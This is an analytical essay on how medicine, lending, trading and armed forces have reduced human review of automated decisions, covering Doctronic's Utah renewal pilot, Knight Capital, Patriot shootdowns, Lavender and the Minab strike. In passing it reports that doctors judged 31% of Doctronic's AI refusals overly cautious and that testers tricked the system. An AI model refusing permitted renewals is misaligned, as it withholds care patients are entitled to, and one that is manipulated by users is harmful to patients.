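In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first system it had allowed to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image. The system looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels of the retina that can lead to blindness. A staff member at a family doctor's practice photographs both eyes, and the software checks whether the pictures are good enough. It then gives either a referral to an eye specialist or advice to repeat the screening in 12 months.

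The evidence came from a trial of 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care practices. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff and colleagues, 2018) compared the software's results with those of an independent reading centre. The centre's experts used more detailed photographs and additional retinal scans, so the software was judged against a better examination than its own. It reached 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity, above the preset targets of 85% and 82.5%, and produced a usable result for 96.1% of participants.

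The system missed about one case in eight and told those patients to come back in a year. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true sensitivity could be below the target. Abràmoff had founded the company that made the system, and that company paid for the trial, although the outside reading centre and the targets set in advance limited its influence on the result.

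The case for accepting those misses is that many people with diabetes skip their yearly eye examination, so the system checks some who would otherwise go unexamined. But patients who would otherwise have seen a specialist lose that examination, and a specialist might have noticed other eye diseases that the software was not designed to detect. The FDA limited the authorisation to adults without a previous diagnosis of retinopathy, and excluded people with symptoms such as persistent vision loss. People whom the system flags still see a specialist, who can correct a false alarm, but nobody routinely reviews the negative results.

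### Utah's prescription pilot

Doctronic, a US health technology company, runs an AI system that renews existing prescriptions in Utah. Renewing a prescription normally requires a licensed professional, and the state has suspended enforcement of some of its rules for the pilot. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (Mello, 2026) describes the pilot as a response to provider shortages and cost barriers.

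A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or its label. The system looks up her latest prescription in a national database, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests. It can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or pass the case to a doctor, but it can't prescribe a new drug or change a dose.

The contract, Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties had signed in October 2025, sets out staged delegation in three phases:

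1. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, the renewal goes out at once and a doctor reviews it afterwards.
3. After that, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

The state later made the first step stricter. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now needs its own 250 renewals and the office's approval before it can advance. The original total of 250 would have averaged about 1.3 renewals for each of the roughly 190 drugs on the list. Under the 3/n bound, 250 renewals without an error would show that a group's error rate is below about 1.2%, if the reviewing doctors recognise every error.

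Public accounts of the next phase don't all match the contract. One of Doctronic's founders told Fortune (2026) that doctors would review a random 10% of cases after the first 250, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* also describes phase two as a 10% sample.

Before the pilot, Doctronic's main evidence was a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, a different task from renewing prescriptions, in which the system's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. Fierce Healthcare reports that in the pilot's first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. When that doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. Doctors considered 31% of the system's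 refusals overly cautious.

Utah's slides for the medical board, *Healthcare AI*, report that doctors agree with the system about as often as they agree with each other. The comparison is sensible because two doctors won't always make the same decision. But the 97% figure counts a case as a success if either doctor approves, which is easier to achieve than agreement with both. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has started an independent evaluation.

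A more basic difficulty is that the doctors judged renewals using information the AI had gathered. If the system failed to ask about a symptom, or a patient forgot to mention a new illness, the reviewer could agree with a renewal that was wrong. In May the state examined whether to require access to patients' existing health records, a question that the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) addresses. The state's slides for the board list improved record requirements among the changes to the pilot.

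The system may also change after doctors have tested it. A founder told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals where it has been too cautious. That could help patients, but agreement rates measured on the cautious version would then be weaker evidence about the new one.

The pilot excludes controlled substances, and Doctronic also left out injectable medicines and ADHD drugs. The state later removed butalbital, a sedative used in headache medicines, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. The list of permitted drugs in the signed agreement included two blood thinners, apixaban and rivaroxaban. A doctor interviewed by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) objected to including blood thinners because they can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer or another source of internal bleeding.

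Every renewal carries the name of a licensed doctor, whom the state's FAQ describes as an accountable practitioner. But the agreement commits the state's licensing division not to enforce its unprofessional conduct rules against a doctor whose only role was to be the named prescriber. Once renewals go out without prior review, the doctor's name still meets a formal requirement, but the doctor no longer makes any decision about them.

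Patients can still sue. The company must carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI or insure itself, and it may not broadly disclaim liability in its terms of use. It is unclear who would ultimately pay. Mello told Marketplace (*Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, 2026) that courts have not decided whether the company bears the responsibility a signing doctor normally has, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet".

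Utah's Medical Licensing Board learned of the Doctronic pilot only after it had started. In April 2026 the board asked the state to suspend the programme immediately, as Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic* reported. Doctors were reviewing every renewal in phase one, as the Utah Department of Commerce stressed in its reply, *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), but the board was worried about the AI authorising renewals independently, which the later phases allow.

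The American College of Physicians has made this objection, opposing AI approval of renewals without a doctor's review at the time. It argues that a renewal request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. The American Medical Association has likewise warned that renewals "aren't routine checkboxes". In its application, Doctronic answers part of this criticism by stating that doctors often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If so, the system's questions could make some renewals more careful than they are now. A fair test would compare the AI's renewals with doctors' ordinary renewals, including hurried ones.

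In May 2026, seven months into the partnership, Doctronic's pilot was still in phase one. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents about three months after the launch, but no robust evidence of benefits yet either. Outside testers had found potential weaknesses when users deliberately tried to trick the system. The original 12-month term ran until October 2026, and any continuation requires a new decision, according to the state's FAQ.

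Utah has approved similar pilots with different requirements. Legion Health must reach more than 98% agreement with doctors over its first 250 requests and more than 99% over the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy. Doctronic's original contract listed agreement with doctors as a benchmark but set no number. If the state measured agreement the same way for both companies, Doctronic's early agreement rate of 91% would be well below Legion's first threshold.

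Another company, Nolla Health, received permission to issue first prescriptions for acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that doctors will approve prescriptions before release for only the first 100 patients. For the next 500, they will review prescriptions daily after release, and later they will review a weekly sample. Nolla's system makes a bigger decision than Doctronic's with fewer advance reviews, but it is limited to topical treatments, such as creams, for milder acne. The law professor Sara Gerke told the publication that Utah can't waive federal law, and asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs FDA review.

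### What came before each removal

| | Check removed | Evidence required first | Human checks that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammography in MASAI | Second reader for about 90% of scans | None for the trial's own change; wider use can draw on its results for 105,934 women | One radiologist reads every scan |
| Laboratory autoverification | Technologist's release of results that pass the rules | Tests of the rules on past or artificial results | Technologists examine held results and run control samples |
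| Eye screening | Clinician's reading of the photographs | A 900-person trial against an independent reading centre | Specialists see patients with positive results |
| Doctronic renewals | Doctor's approval before release | Doctors' review of 250 renewals per medicine group, and state approval | Doctors see escalated cases and review others afterwards; pharmacists can query any renewal |

More authority was transferred without more evidence. MASAI kept a radiologist on every scan and still followed women for two years to find the cancers that screening had missed. Doctronic's system can take over the whole approval based on doctors' agreement with its recommendations, a less direct measure of harm to patients. The contract requires the company to report any harm it learns of, but the yearly review of clinical outcomes is part of phase three, when no doctor will look at most renewals.

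## How have lenders and trading firms moved approval into software?

Lenders, like screening programmes, may not learn for months or years that a decision was wrong, because borrowers rarely default at once. Trading firms can find out within minutes, but their computers may have sent millions more orders by then. Many lenders have let software approve the easier applications and kept people to decide the rest. Trading firms can't have a person read each order, so their staff set limits in advance and software enforces them.

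### Mortgage underwriting in the 1990s

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy home loans from US lenders and bundle them into securities. Traditionally, an underwriter at the lender read each application and judged it against the companies' guidelines. In 1995 both companies introduced software to do this, Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter and Freddie Mac's Loan Prospector. The programs estimated the risk of default from the applicant's credit history and finances, the size of the loan and the value of the home.

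If the software estimated that the risk was low enough, the lender could sell the loan without a separate judgment from its own underwriter. Staff still had to confirm that the income and other entries were accurate. The software referred doubtful applications to an underwriter, who could still approve them. In practice, authority over the easier cases moved from the lender to the company that would buy the loan.

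Gates, Perry and Zorn (2002), in *Automated Underwriting in Mortgage Lending*, compared underwriting software with human underwriters on loans that Freddie Mac had already bought. The software predicted defaults more accurately, and they concluded it allowed lenders to approve more borrowers, especially from underserved groups. But the comparison could not include applicants whom lenders had turned away, since nobody knows whether they would have repaid. Freddie Mac staff also took part in the study, and the company had an interest in the result.

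A randomised experiment in car lending gives stronger evidence, though about a different kind of loan. *Rise of the Machines* reports that algorithmic underwriting produced 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates than human underwriting. People and software did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but the human underwriters did much worse on riskier and more complex ones.

This weakens the case for referring doubtful applications to a person. When a model's prediction is uncertain, the underwriter may not know anything more about the application. The gap was also wider at approval thresholds where underwriters' own interests were more likely to conflict with the lender's, so incentives may have been part of the problem.

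### A score for the loan committee

A score can also inform a human decision without replacing it. *The Incentive Effect of Scores* (Paravisini and Schoar, 2015) tested this at BancaMia, a Colombian bank that lends to very small businesses. Most of its borrowers have no audited accounts, so a loan officer might estimate a restaurant's sales by counting the tables served at lunch.

The officer then takes the application to a committee that includes the branch manager and one or two credit specialists. If the committee can't decide, it sends the officer back for more information or passes the case to a regional manager, who supervises 15 to 80 offices.

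The experiment ran for four months in eight branches and covered about 1,400 applications. As each discussion began, a research assistant randomly assigned the application to one of three procedures:

- The committee decided as usual, without a score.
- The committee saw a score, based on the loan officer's information, that estimated the risk of default.
- The committee recorded a provisional decision, knowing that the score would follow, and could change it after seeing the score.

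Without a score, committees failed to reach a decision in 11% of cases. Scores reduced that share by 4.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 1 to 8 points), or about 42%. Referrals to regional managers fell by 48%, though committees without a score had referred only 16 of 335 applications. Committees with scores also spent 16% longer on each case, and the extra time went mainly to the harder ones.

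About three-quarters of the increase in decisions under the provisional procedure came before the committee had seen the score. The score used only information already in the file. Paravisini and Schoar therefore conclude that scores worked mainly by giving committee members a stronger incentive to use what they knew. For example, a member might be more willing to back a difficult loan if a score could later help justify it, but the experiment could not identify the exact reason.

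This result contradicts the concern, based on Athey and her colleagues' model, that people will make less effort when AI takes over part of their job, possibly because BancaMia's committees still made the decision. The regional managers lost some authority to the committees below them rather than to the software.

Loan quality doesn't seem to have suffered. The default rate fell by 1.2 percentage points relative to similar branches outside the trial, though this was significant only at the 10% level. The number of loans and the total amount lent did not change detectably. By the third month, committees were deciding roughly as many cases without a score as with one, probably because they had learned to guess the score, in which case the experiment understates the effect.

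The trial supports letting a committee with a score settle cases that would otherwise go to a senior manager, but it did not test decisions based on a score alone. Paravisini and Schoar cite a study of such lending by Berg, Puri and Rocholl, in which loan officers paid by volume distorted the information they entered. The officers had lost their formal say over loans but could still influence the outcome through the data.

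### Giving lenders more say over a model

*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) tested the opposite change, giving people more control over a model's recommendations. The lenders were 428 suppliers that let business customers pay later, with an average of more than 7,000 customers each. They relied on Credit2B, a platform that used a neural network to predict whether a customer would pay on time and turned that prediction into a recommended credit limit.

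From 30 November 2018, a randomly chosen half of the suppliers could raise or lower the limit with a slider, while the other half saw only the model's figure. A supplier with the slider who knew that a customer had just won a large contract could, for instance, raise a $50,000 limit to $70,000.

Suppliers without the slider still had some discretion to depart from the model. Across the sample, actual lending differed from the recommended limit by an average of 62%, and company rules determined how far staff could deviate. The experiment therefore compared more discretion with less, rather than human decisions with automated ones.

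The suppliers with the slider did not detectably change their total lending, but they shifted credit towards customers whom the model rated as riskier. Over the next two months, their rate of missed payments nevertheless improved by 13% more than that of the other suppliers. The results varied by type of customer:

| Customers | Effect of extra discretion on payment |
|---|---|
| Private firms without social media accounts | Fewer missed payments |
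| Private firms with social media accounts | No detectable difference |
| Publicly traded companies | No detectable difference |
| Customers with many competing suppliers | More missed payments |

Discretion helped most with firms the model probably had the least information about. It did harm where suppliers were competing for business, but they may have taken that risk deliberately. Orders grew 68% more among suppliers with the slider, although the data could not show which customers placed them. A model trained only to predict late payment can't weigh the value of a sale against the risk of losing money on it.

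Two months is a short period for judging credit decisions. Costello and colleagues chose the customer groups based on earlier theory but did not register them in advance, so the differences between groups are less certain than the overall result. Costello also sat on the platform's advisory board.

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) examines a company that lends to small businesses, where loan officers made the final decision after seeing an AI recommendation. The officers added more profit when they used more "soft" information, such as personal impressions that are hard to enter in a form, and less when their interests conflicted with the lender's.

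In a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University, loan officers made fairer and more accurate decisions when they were encouraged to question the AI's advice (ASU News, *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, 2026).

These studies support giving a person the final decision when she knows something relevant that the model doesn't and gains nothing personally from approving a bad loan. An officer who just follows the score adds cost but no information. In Europe, after the SCHUFA ruling, her signature may not prevent the score from counting as an automated decision.

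### Preset limits in trading

In November 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, adopted the market access rule (Rule 15c3-5). It applies to brokers with direct access to a stock exchange or similar trading system, and to brokers that let customers trade through their access (*Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access*, Federal Register, 2010).

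The rule's text, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), requires controls reasonably designed to do the following before an order reaches the market:

- Reject orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, for each customer and for the broker as a whole.
- Reject orders whose price or size is outside reasonable bounds, or that appear to be duplicates.
- Block people and accounts that the broker has not authorised.

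Suppose a broker gives a customer a limit of $10 million, and the customer's existing trades and open orders already use $9.7 million. The software will reject a further order for $500,000, even if the trade would have been profitable. A person decided earlier how much the broker was willing to risk on this customer, and the software applies that limit to every order without anyone judging the order on its merits.

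The broker must keep the financial controls under its "direct and exclusive control", so it can't leave them to the customer whose trading they are meant to limit. Surveillance staff must receive reports immediately after each trade. The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

This arrangement depends on who can change the limits. A limit doesn't restrain a trader who can get it raised whenever he reaches it. In *Market Access Rule*, FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, reports that some firms had unreasonable limits. Others lacked adequate procedures for approving changes during the trading day or for making sure that temporary increases expired.

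### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. A year after brokers first had to comply with the market access rule, a software error cost Knight more than $460 million. Knight accepted the SEC's 2013 order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, without admitting or denying most of its findings.

Knight's order router split each customer order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. Its servers still contained Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg needed a counter to detect when a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

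In July 2012 Knight prepared the router for a new New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors. The new code reused a flag that had once activated Power Peg. Staff installed it in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Knight did not require a second technician to check the work. Installing the code in stages helped little because the servers handled no live orders from the programme until it started on 1 August.

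At about 8:01 that morning, an internal system began sending e-mails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight staff received 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. The company had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

After the market opened, seven servers processed the new orders correctly. The eighth activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders because its check for when to stop no longer worked. The router turned 212 customer orders into millions of smaller ones, which led to more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others.

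Senior staff saw a large position building up at the open but could not quickly find its source. Technicians tried to fix the router while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

Knight did have controls, but none of them could stop these orders:

| Control | Why it failed |
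|---|---|
| Checks on orders before they reached the router | The fault was inside the router, and no control compared the orders leaving it with those entering it |
| Cap on how far an order's price could be from the market price | It did not apply to these orders, which Knight had received before the market opened |
| $2 million limit on the account where the positions accumulated | Knight had not connected it to software that could block orders |
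| Screen for monitoring positions | It gave no automatic alerts, did not show the limits, and lagged when trading was heavy |

The unwanted positions totaled about $6.65 billion. At the average pace of those 45 minutes, they would have passed the $2 million limit in about one second, which is too fast for a person watching a screen to enforce it, though software could have. Staff could still have reduced the loss by disconnecting the router, but they had no clear guidance on when to do so.

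The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the incident. If such a check cost $100, it would pay for itself by preventing one loss of this size in 4.6 million installations. Knight would have estimated a much smaller benefit from its own record, which contained no comparable loss. The cost rule can therefore undervalue a check when severe errors are rare.

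Knight had received a smaller warning in October 2011, when a trading desk mistakenly used test data to generate live price quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not check whether other systems could send erroneous orders. Its first compliance assessment had mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

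In March 2012 Knight's chief executive signed the annual certificate. He did not notice that, because of a drafting mistake, it stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied. Knight later paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

### What bank supervisors expect of models

Preset limits restrict the damage from wrong decisions. Banks also need to know how often a model is likely to be wrong before they rely on it, which is the purpose of model validation. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, jointly replaced the guidance on this subject that US bank supervisors had used since 2011. *Model Risk Management* (2026), an OCC bulletin, summarises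 the new guidance.

The guidance covers testing during development, validation, continued monitoring, and clear responsibility for each model. Validation includes checking a model's "conceptual soundness", meaning whether its method and assumptions suit its purpose, and comparing its predictions with what happened. Banks should also validate models they buy from outside suppliers.

A bank can't fully check a lending model against outcomes, because it never learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Underwriters who sometimes approve applicants the model would reject provide some of the missing evidence, so a bank that removes them may find it harder to discover that its model rejects good borrowers. The bank could keep some of this evidence by approving a small random sample of applicants the model would reject, but this would lead to some extra defaults.

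The guidance sets no error rate or number of test cases that a model must reach before a bank reduces human review. It contains no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that they can still do so when poor risk management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. Supervisors expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

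The guidance does not treat software that follows fixed rules as a model unless it is based on statistical, economic or financial theory. The guidance might therefore not cover a counting error in an order router like Knight's, although the market access rule would still apply.

It also excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the bulletin calls "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks that use them are still subject to oversight. Roval AI's blog post *SR 26-2 lands* quotes a footnote that leaves the choice of controls for excluded tools to a bank's own risk management. The supervisors also announced plans to ask for information on how banks use these systems.

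A separate OCC framework (2026) gives examiners some more specific material on banks' use of what it calls "Super Intelligence", including agents, in areas such as lending, payments and fraud detection. It has sections on human approval, human monitoring, testing and independent audit, and offers an illustrative method for sorting uses by risk.

State agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, have a similar tool. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the agencies' umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners in September. Later that month, state attorneys general urged Congress to reverse the federal agencies' approach of leaving AI agents out of their guidance, according to *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026).

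## How have armed forces shortened the path from detection to firing?

Knight's router did its damage before staff could find the fault. Air defence crews can have even less time, since a missile may arrive within minutes of appearing on radar. They also cannot undo a shot at the wrong aircraft. Armed forces have therefore let software classify threats and sometimes fire at them. More recently, they have used software to speed up attacks on buildings and people, where the time pressure comes mostly from the attackers' own plans.

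### Who decides at each step

The US military divides a strike into finding, fixing, tracking, targeting, engaging and assessing, a sequence soldiers call the kill chain. Different people traditionally make the decisions in this sequence.

| Step | Who traditionally decides |
|---|---|
| Identify a possible target | An intelligence analyst |
| Check that the target is valid and lawful | Targeting staff and military lawyers |
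| Decide whether to strike, and in what order | A commander |
| Match the target to a weapon and a unit | Staff who coordinate artillery, missiles and aircraft |
| Fire | The crew of the weapon |
| Assess the result | Intelligence analysts |

Planners choose some targets long in advance. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes this process at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. The command has built up its target list over decades, and military lawyers scrutinise it. Reviewers look at each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems odd, they would normally ask for a computer comparison of old and new satellite images.

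Another procedure, target vetting, checks whether the underlying intelligence is accurate, but it is optional, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on reporting by the Los Angeles Times. There is no time for these procedures when a missile is incoming, and a single crew may have to identify the object and fire within a minute.

### Patriot batteries in 2003

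Patriot is a US air defence system that fires at aircraft and ballistic missiles. Its radar tracks airborne objects, and its software classifies them by features such as speed, altitude and flight path. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must approve each launch. In automatic mode, the system fires at anything it classifies as a threat unless an operator vetoes the launch.

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles. They also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. The crew fired on the first, a British Tornado jet, after the software classified it as a radar-homing missile. The signal that should have identified the jet as friendly did not get through. A British inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, and that their training had concentrated on generic threats rather than on spotting false alarms.

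The second was a US Navy F/A-18, which the software had classified as a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies autonomous weapons, describes the incident in *Army of None* (2018). After the loss of the Tornado, crews kept their launchers on standby so that a person would control any firing. When the false missile track appeared, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready" in preparation. The battery was still in automatic mode, so it fired.

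The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, published a summary of its review in 2005. It counted about 41,000 coalition flights during the campaign, more than 4,000 for every enemy ballistic missile. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, a low rate of about one per 20,000 flights. But those two were among only 11 engagements, so 18% of the targets Patriot fired at were friendly. When real threats are this rare, a worrying share of even a very accurate classifier's alarms will be false.

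The board found that the identification equipment had performed poorly and that batteries had too little information from other units about who was in the air. It also criticised the way crews worked. Their procedures were largely automatic, and the army had trained them to trust the software. This suited the heavy missile attacks Patriot was meant for but was poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft. The board recommended more operator control, with new software, displays and training to support it.

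John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, studied the crews after the shootdowns and returned to the subject in *Patriot Wars* (2017). Tests before the war had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but neither software changes nor training had adequately addressed the problem. Automation had turned operators into monitors, who spent long shifts watching a system that rarely required them to act. The army still trained them mainly in routine drills.

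Hawley doubted that returning crews to semi-automatic mode would be enough. An operator with one minute to decide can overrule the software only if she understands how it classifies objects and where it tends to go wrong. He argued that more automation therefore requires more expert crews, which creates a difficulty for an organisation that automates partly so it can use less experienced people. The Tornado case supports his view, since the crew had formal authority to hold fire but lacked the knowledge to use it.

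### Lavender

In April 2024, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew news site Local Call published an investigation by Yuval Abraham into how the Israeli army chose people to attack in Gaza. Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers told him about software called Lavender, which scored residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. At one stage it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

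The officers said the army approved wide use of these lists about two weeks into the war. Before that, staff had checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that about 90% were connected with Hamas. After the approval, officers did not have to examine the intelligence behind each name. One said he spent about 20 seconds per target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, and that he added nothing except a stamp of approval.

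If this account is right, the army measured an error rate before it relaxed the check, which many organisations fail to do, but the rate it accepted was high. At a 10% error rate, a list of 37,000 people would include 3,700 marked by mistake. With a sample of 300 names, a finding of 90% accuracy is compatible with a true error rate of about 7% to 14%.

The sample also didn't cover whether the person was at the address or who else was in the house. One source told Abraham that the number of targets depended on the threshold the army set for counting someone as a militant. Lowering that threshold brings in more doubtful cases, so an accuracy figure measured at a higher threshold no longer applies.

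At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 working hours. Confirming that a target is male would catch cases where the software had marked a woman, but almost none where it had marked the wrong man. For those errors, the detection rate d in the cost rule would have been close to zero, regardless of the officer's formal power to refuse.

The Israeli army disputed the account. It denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one, and called its information systems "merely tools for analysts in the target identification process". It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts must examine each target independently to confirm that it meets the conditions of international law. Six officers described the same practice, which is substantial evidence, but readers cannot check who they were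 or how much of the army's work they saw. Logs of approval times and rejected names would settle much of the dispute.

### The Maven Smart System

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to apply machine learning to intelligence. It led to the Maven Smart System, decision-support software from the US company Palantir that many American commands now use. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the system through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon.

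Without Maven, soldiers collected and processed sensor data, asked for permission to fire, chose a munition and granted permission in separate manual steps. The software links these steps by highlighting objects in images for an analyst, passing the analyst's request to the people who choose targets, sending their decision to a firing unit and returning the case to analysts who examine the damage. The chain of command still approves each strike. Albergotti reports that users can now plan a strike in minutes instead of hours or days by clicking and dragging within a single program.

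In the exercises, a cell of about 20 people matched the performance of a US targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The 2003 cell had more than 2,000 staff, and many consider it the most efficient in US military history. The corps started with simulations and progressed to live fire at practice targets, while developers revised the software in 90-day cycles. When soldiers noticed that an algorithm was doing worse in changing weather, they could work with the developers to improve it.

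This was a serious way to test software, but the commanding general judged progress by the efficiency of targeting. The comparison with 2003 therefore covers staffing and speed, which are the cost of a decision in the cost rule. It doesn't measure the error rate, which is how often each cell would have picked the wrong target.

According to Pentagon data published by Bloomberg in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30%. These figures are old, and the algorithms have probably changed a good deal since then. Still, at the time, the army had a strong case for the system's speed even though trained people were better at recognising what was in the picture.

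Army leaders hope that Maven will eventually support 1,000 decisions an hour on which targets to choose or dismiss. If a 20-person cell shared those decisions equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. That may be enough to dismiss an obvious false alarm, but it leaves little time to look for reasons a plausible target might be wrong.

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 was a much larger test. Klare (2026) reported in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. The attackers hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, according to O'Connor (2026) in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*.

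Accounts differ on how much the AI contributed. The Decoder reports that Claude, a language model made by Anthropic and built into Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti describes a smaller role, in which language models scanned and summarised documents. He adds that the military's AI mostly helps find unknown or moving targets, while sites such as military bases usually come from lists people drew up earlier.

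Hitting many targets was also a poor measure of success. By July Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, had reportedly told the White House that the target list was mostly exhausted, yet the war continued. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the war, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school, which stood beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, while O'Connor counts 156 dead, including 120 children. Just Security, a legal journal, cites video of an American Tomahawk missile hitting the base that day and photographs of fragments consistent with a Tomahawk. The United States is the only country in the war known to operate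 these missiles.

The Minab school had once been part of the base. Satellite images showed a single compound in 2013, but by 2016 they showed a fence between the two and a separate entrance for the school, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). In 2019 an American analyst noted the changes in a digital tool. The Decoder reports that this tool was not connected to the official target database, which dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entries. The database's replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the building several times after 2019, but nobody updated its entry in the database.

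Two people briefed on the military's preliminary findings told CNN that Central Command created the coordinates for the strike from outdated information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency (*US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*).

In July, CNN's sources added that the Pentagon's software for developing targets had displayed warnings that information on sites in Iran was badly out of date and should be verified again. Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports that senior commanders bypassed those warnings and approved the strikes. Two sources said they did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets for the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school.

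In March, Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed people rather than AI. They argued that analysts had overlooked changes in satellite images and public information about the school, and that software might have caught both. The later report of ignored warnings partly supports them. But software can only compare the data it receives, and the 2019 note never reached the target database. Lawfare also argues that the problem lies with the Defense Department, not the presence of AI in the kill chain.

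O'Connor, writing in late November, lists outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI among the causes cited in media reports. The evidence for the first two includes named databases, dates and descriptions of what people did. There is much less evidence for over-reliance on AI, since public accounts do not identify an AI output that someone wrongly accepted.

The official findings remain secret. A general from outside Central Command led the investigation, and the command received an initial report in April. According to Cohen's sources, by early July the military had not ordered the usual third stage of its damage assessment, in which analysts review all the relevant intelligence. A US official told him that the investigation replaced this stage, and that the command needed more time because the failures went back years and involved many layers.

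In July, members of Congress called on the Pentagon to publish the findings of its probe into the Iran school strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Crust News relayed a Bloomberg report that officials would hold the findings back until after the 3 November elections at the earliest (*Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms*, 2026). The Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November, according to O'Connor.

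On the present evidence, wartime haste explains the strike better than trust in AI does, since commanders dismissed a warning from their software. The reviewers mistakenly trusted a database, an older and less conspicuous kind of automated system. Adding people to the approval process would have helped little if they had all looked at the same old entry. Azevedo's simulations showed the same weakness in workflows where several steps depend on one source.

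Maven may still have contributed indirectly. It can rank targets and route requests quickly, but it doesn't update the intelligence behind them. The New Arab reports that analysts were unable to update all the information before the attack began. If verifying a site took half an hour, checking 1,000 sites would take 500 hours, or one eight-hour day for about 63 analysts. That effort is small compared with the harm of striking a school, but it is an obstacle for a command that wants to attack at once. When approval gets faster, these checks become the bottleneck and therefore the obvious step to skip.

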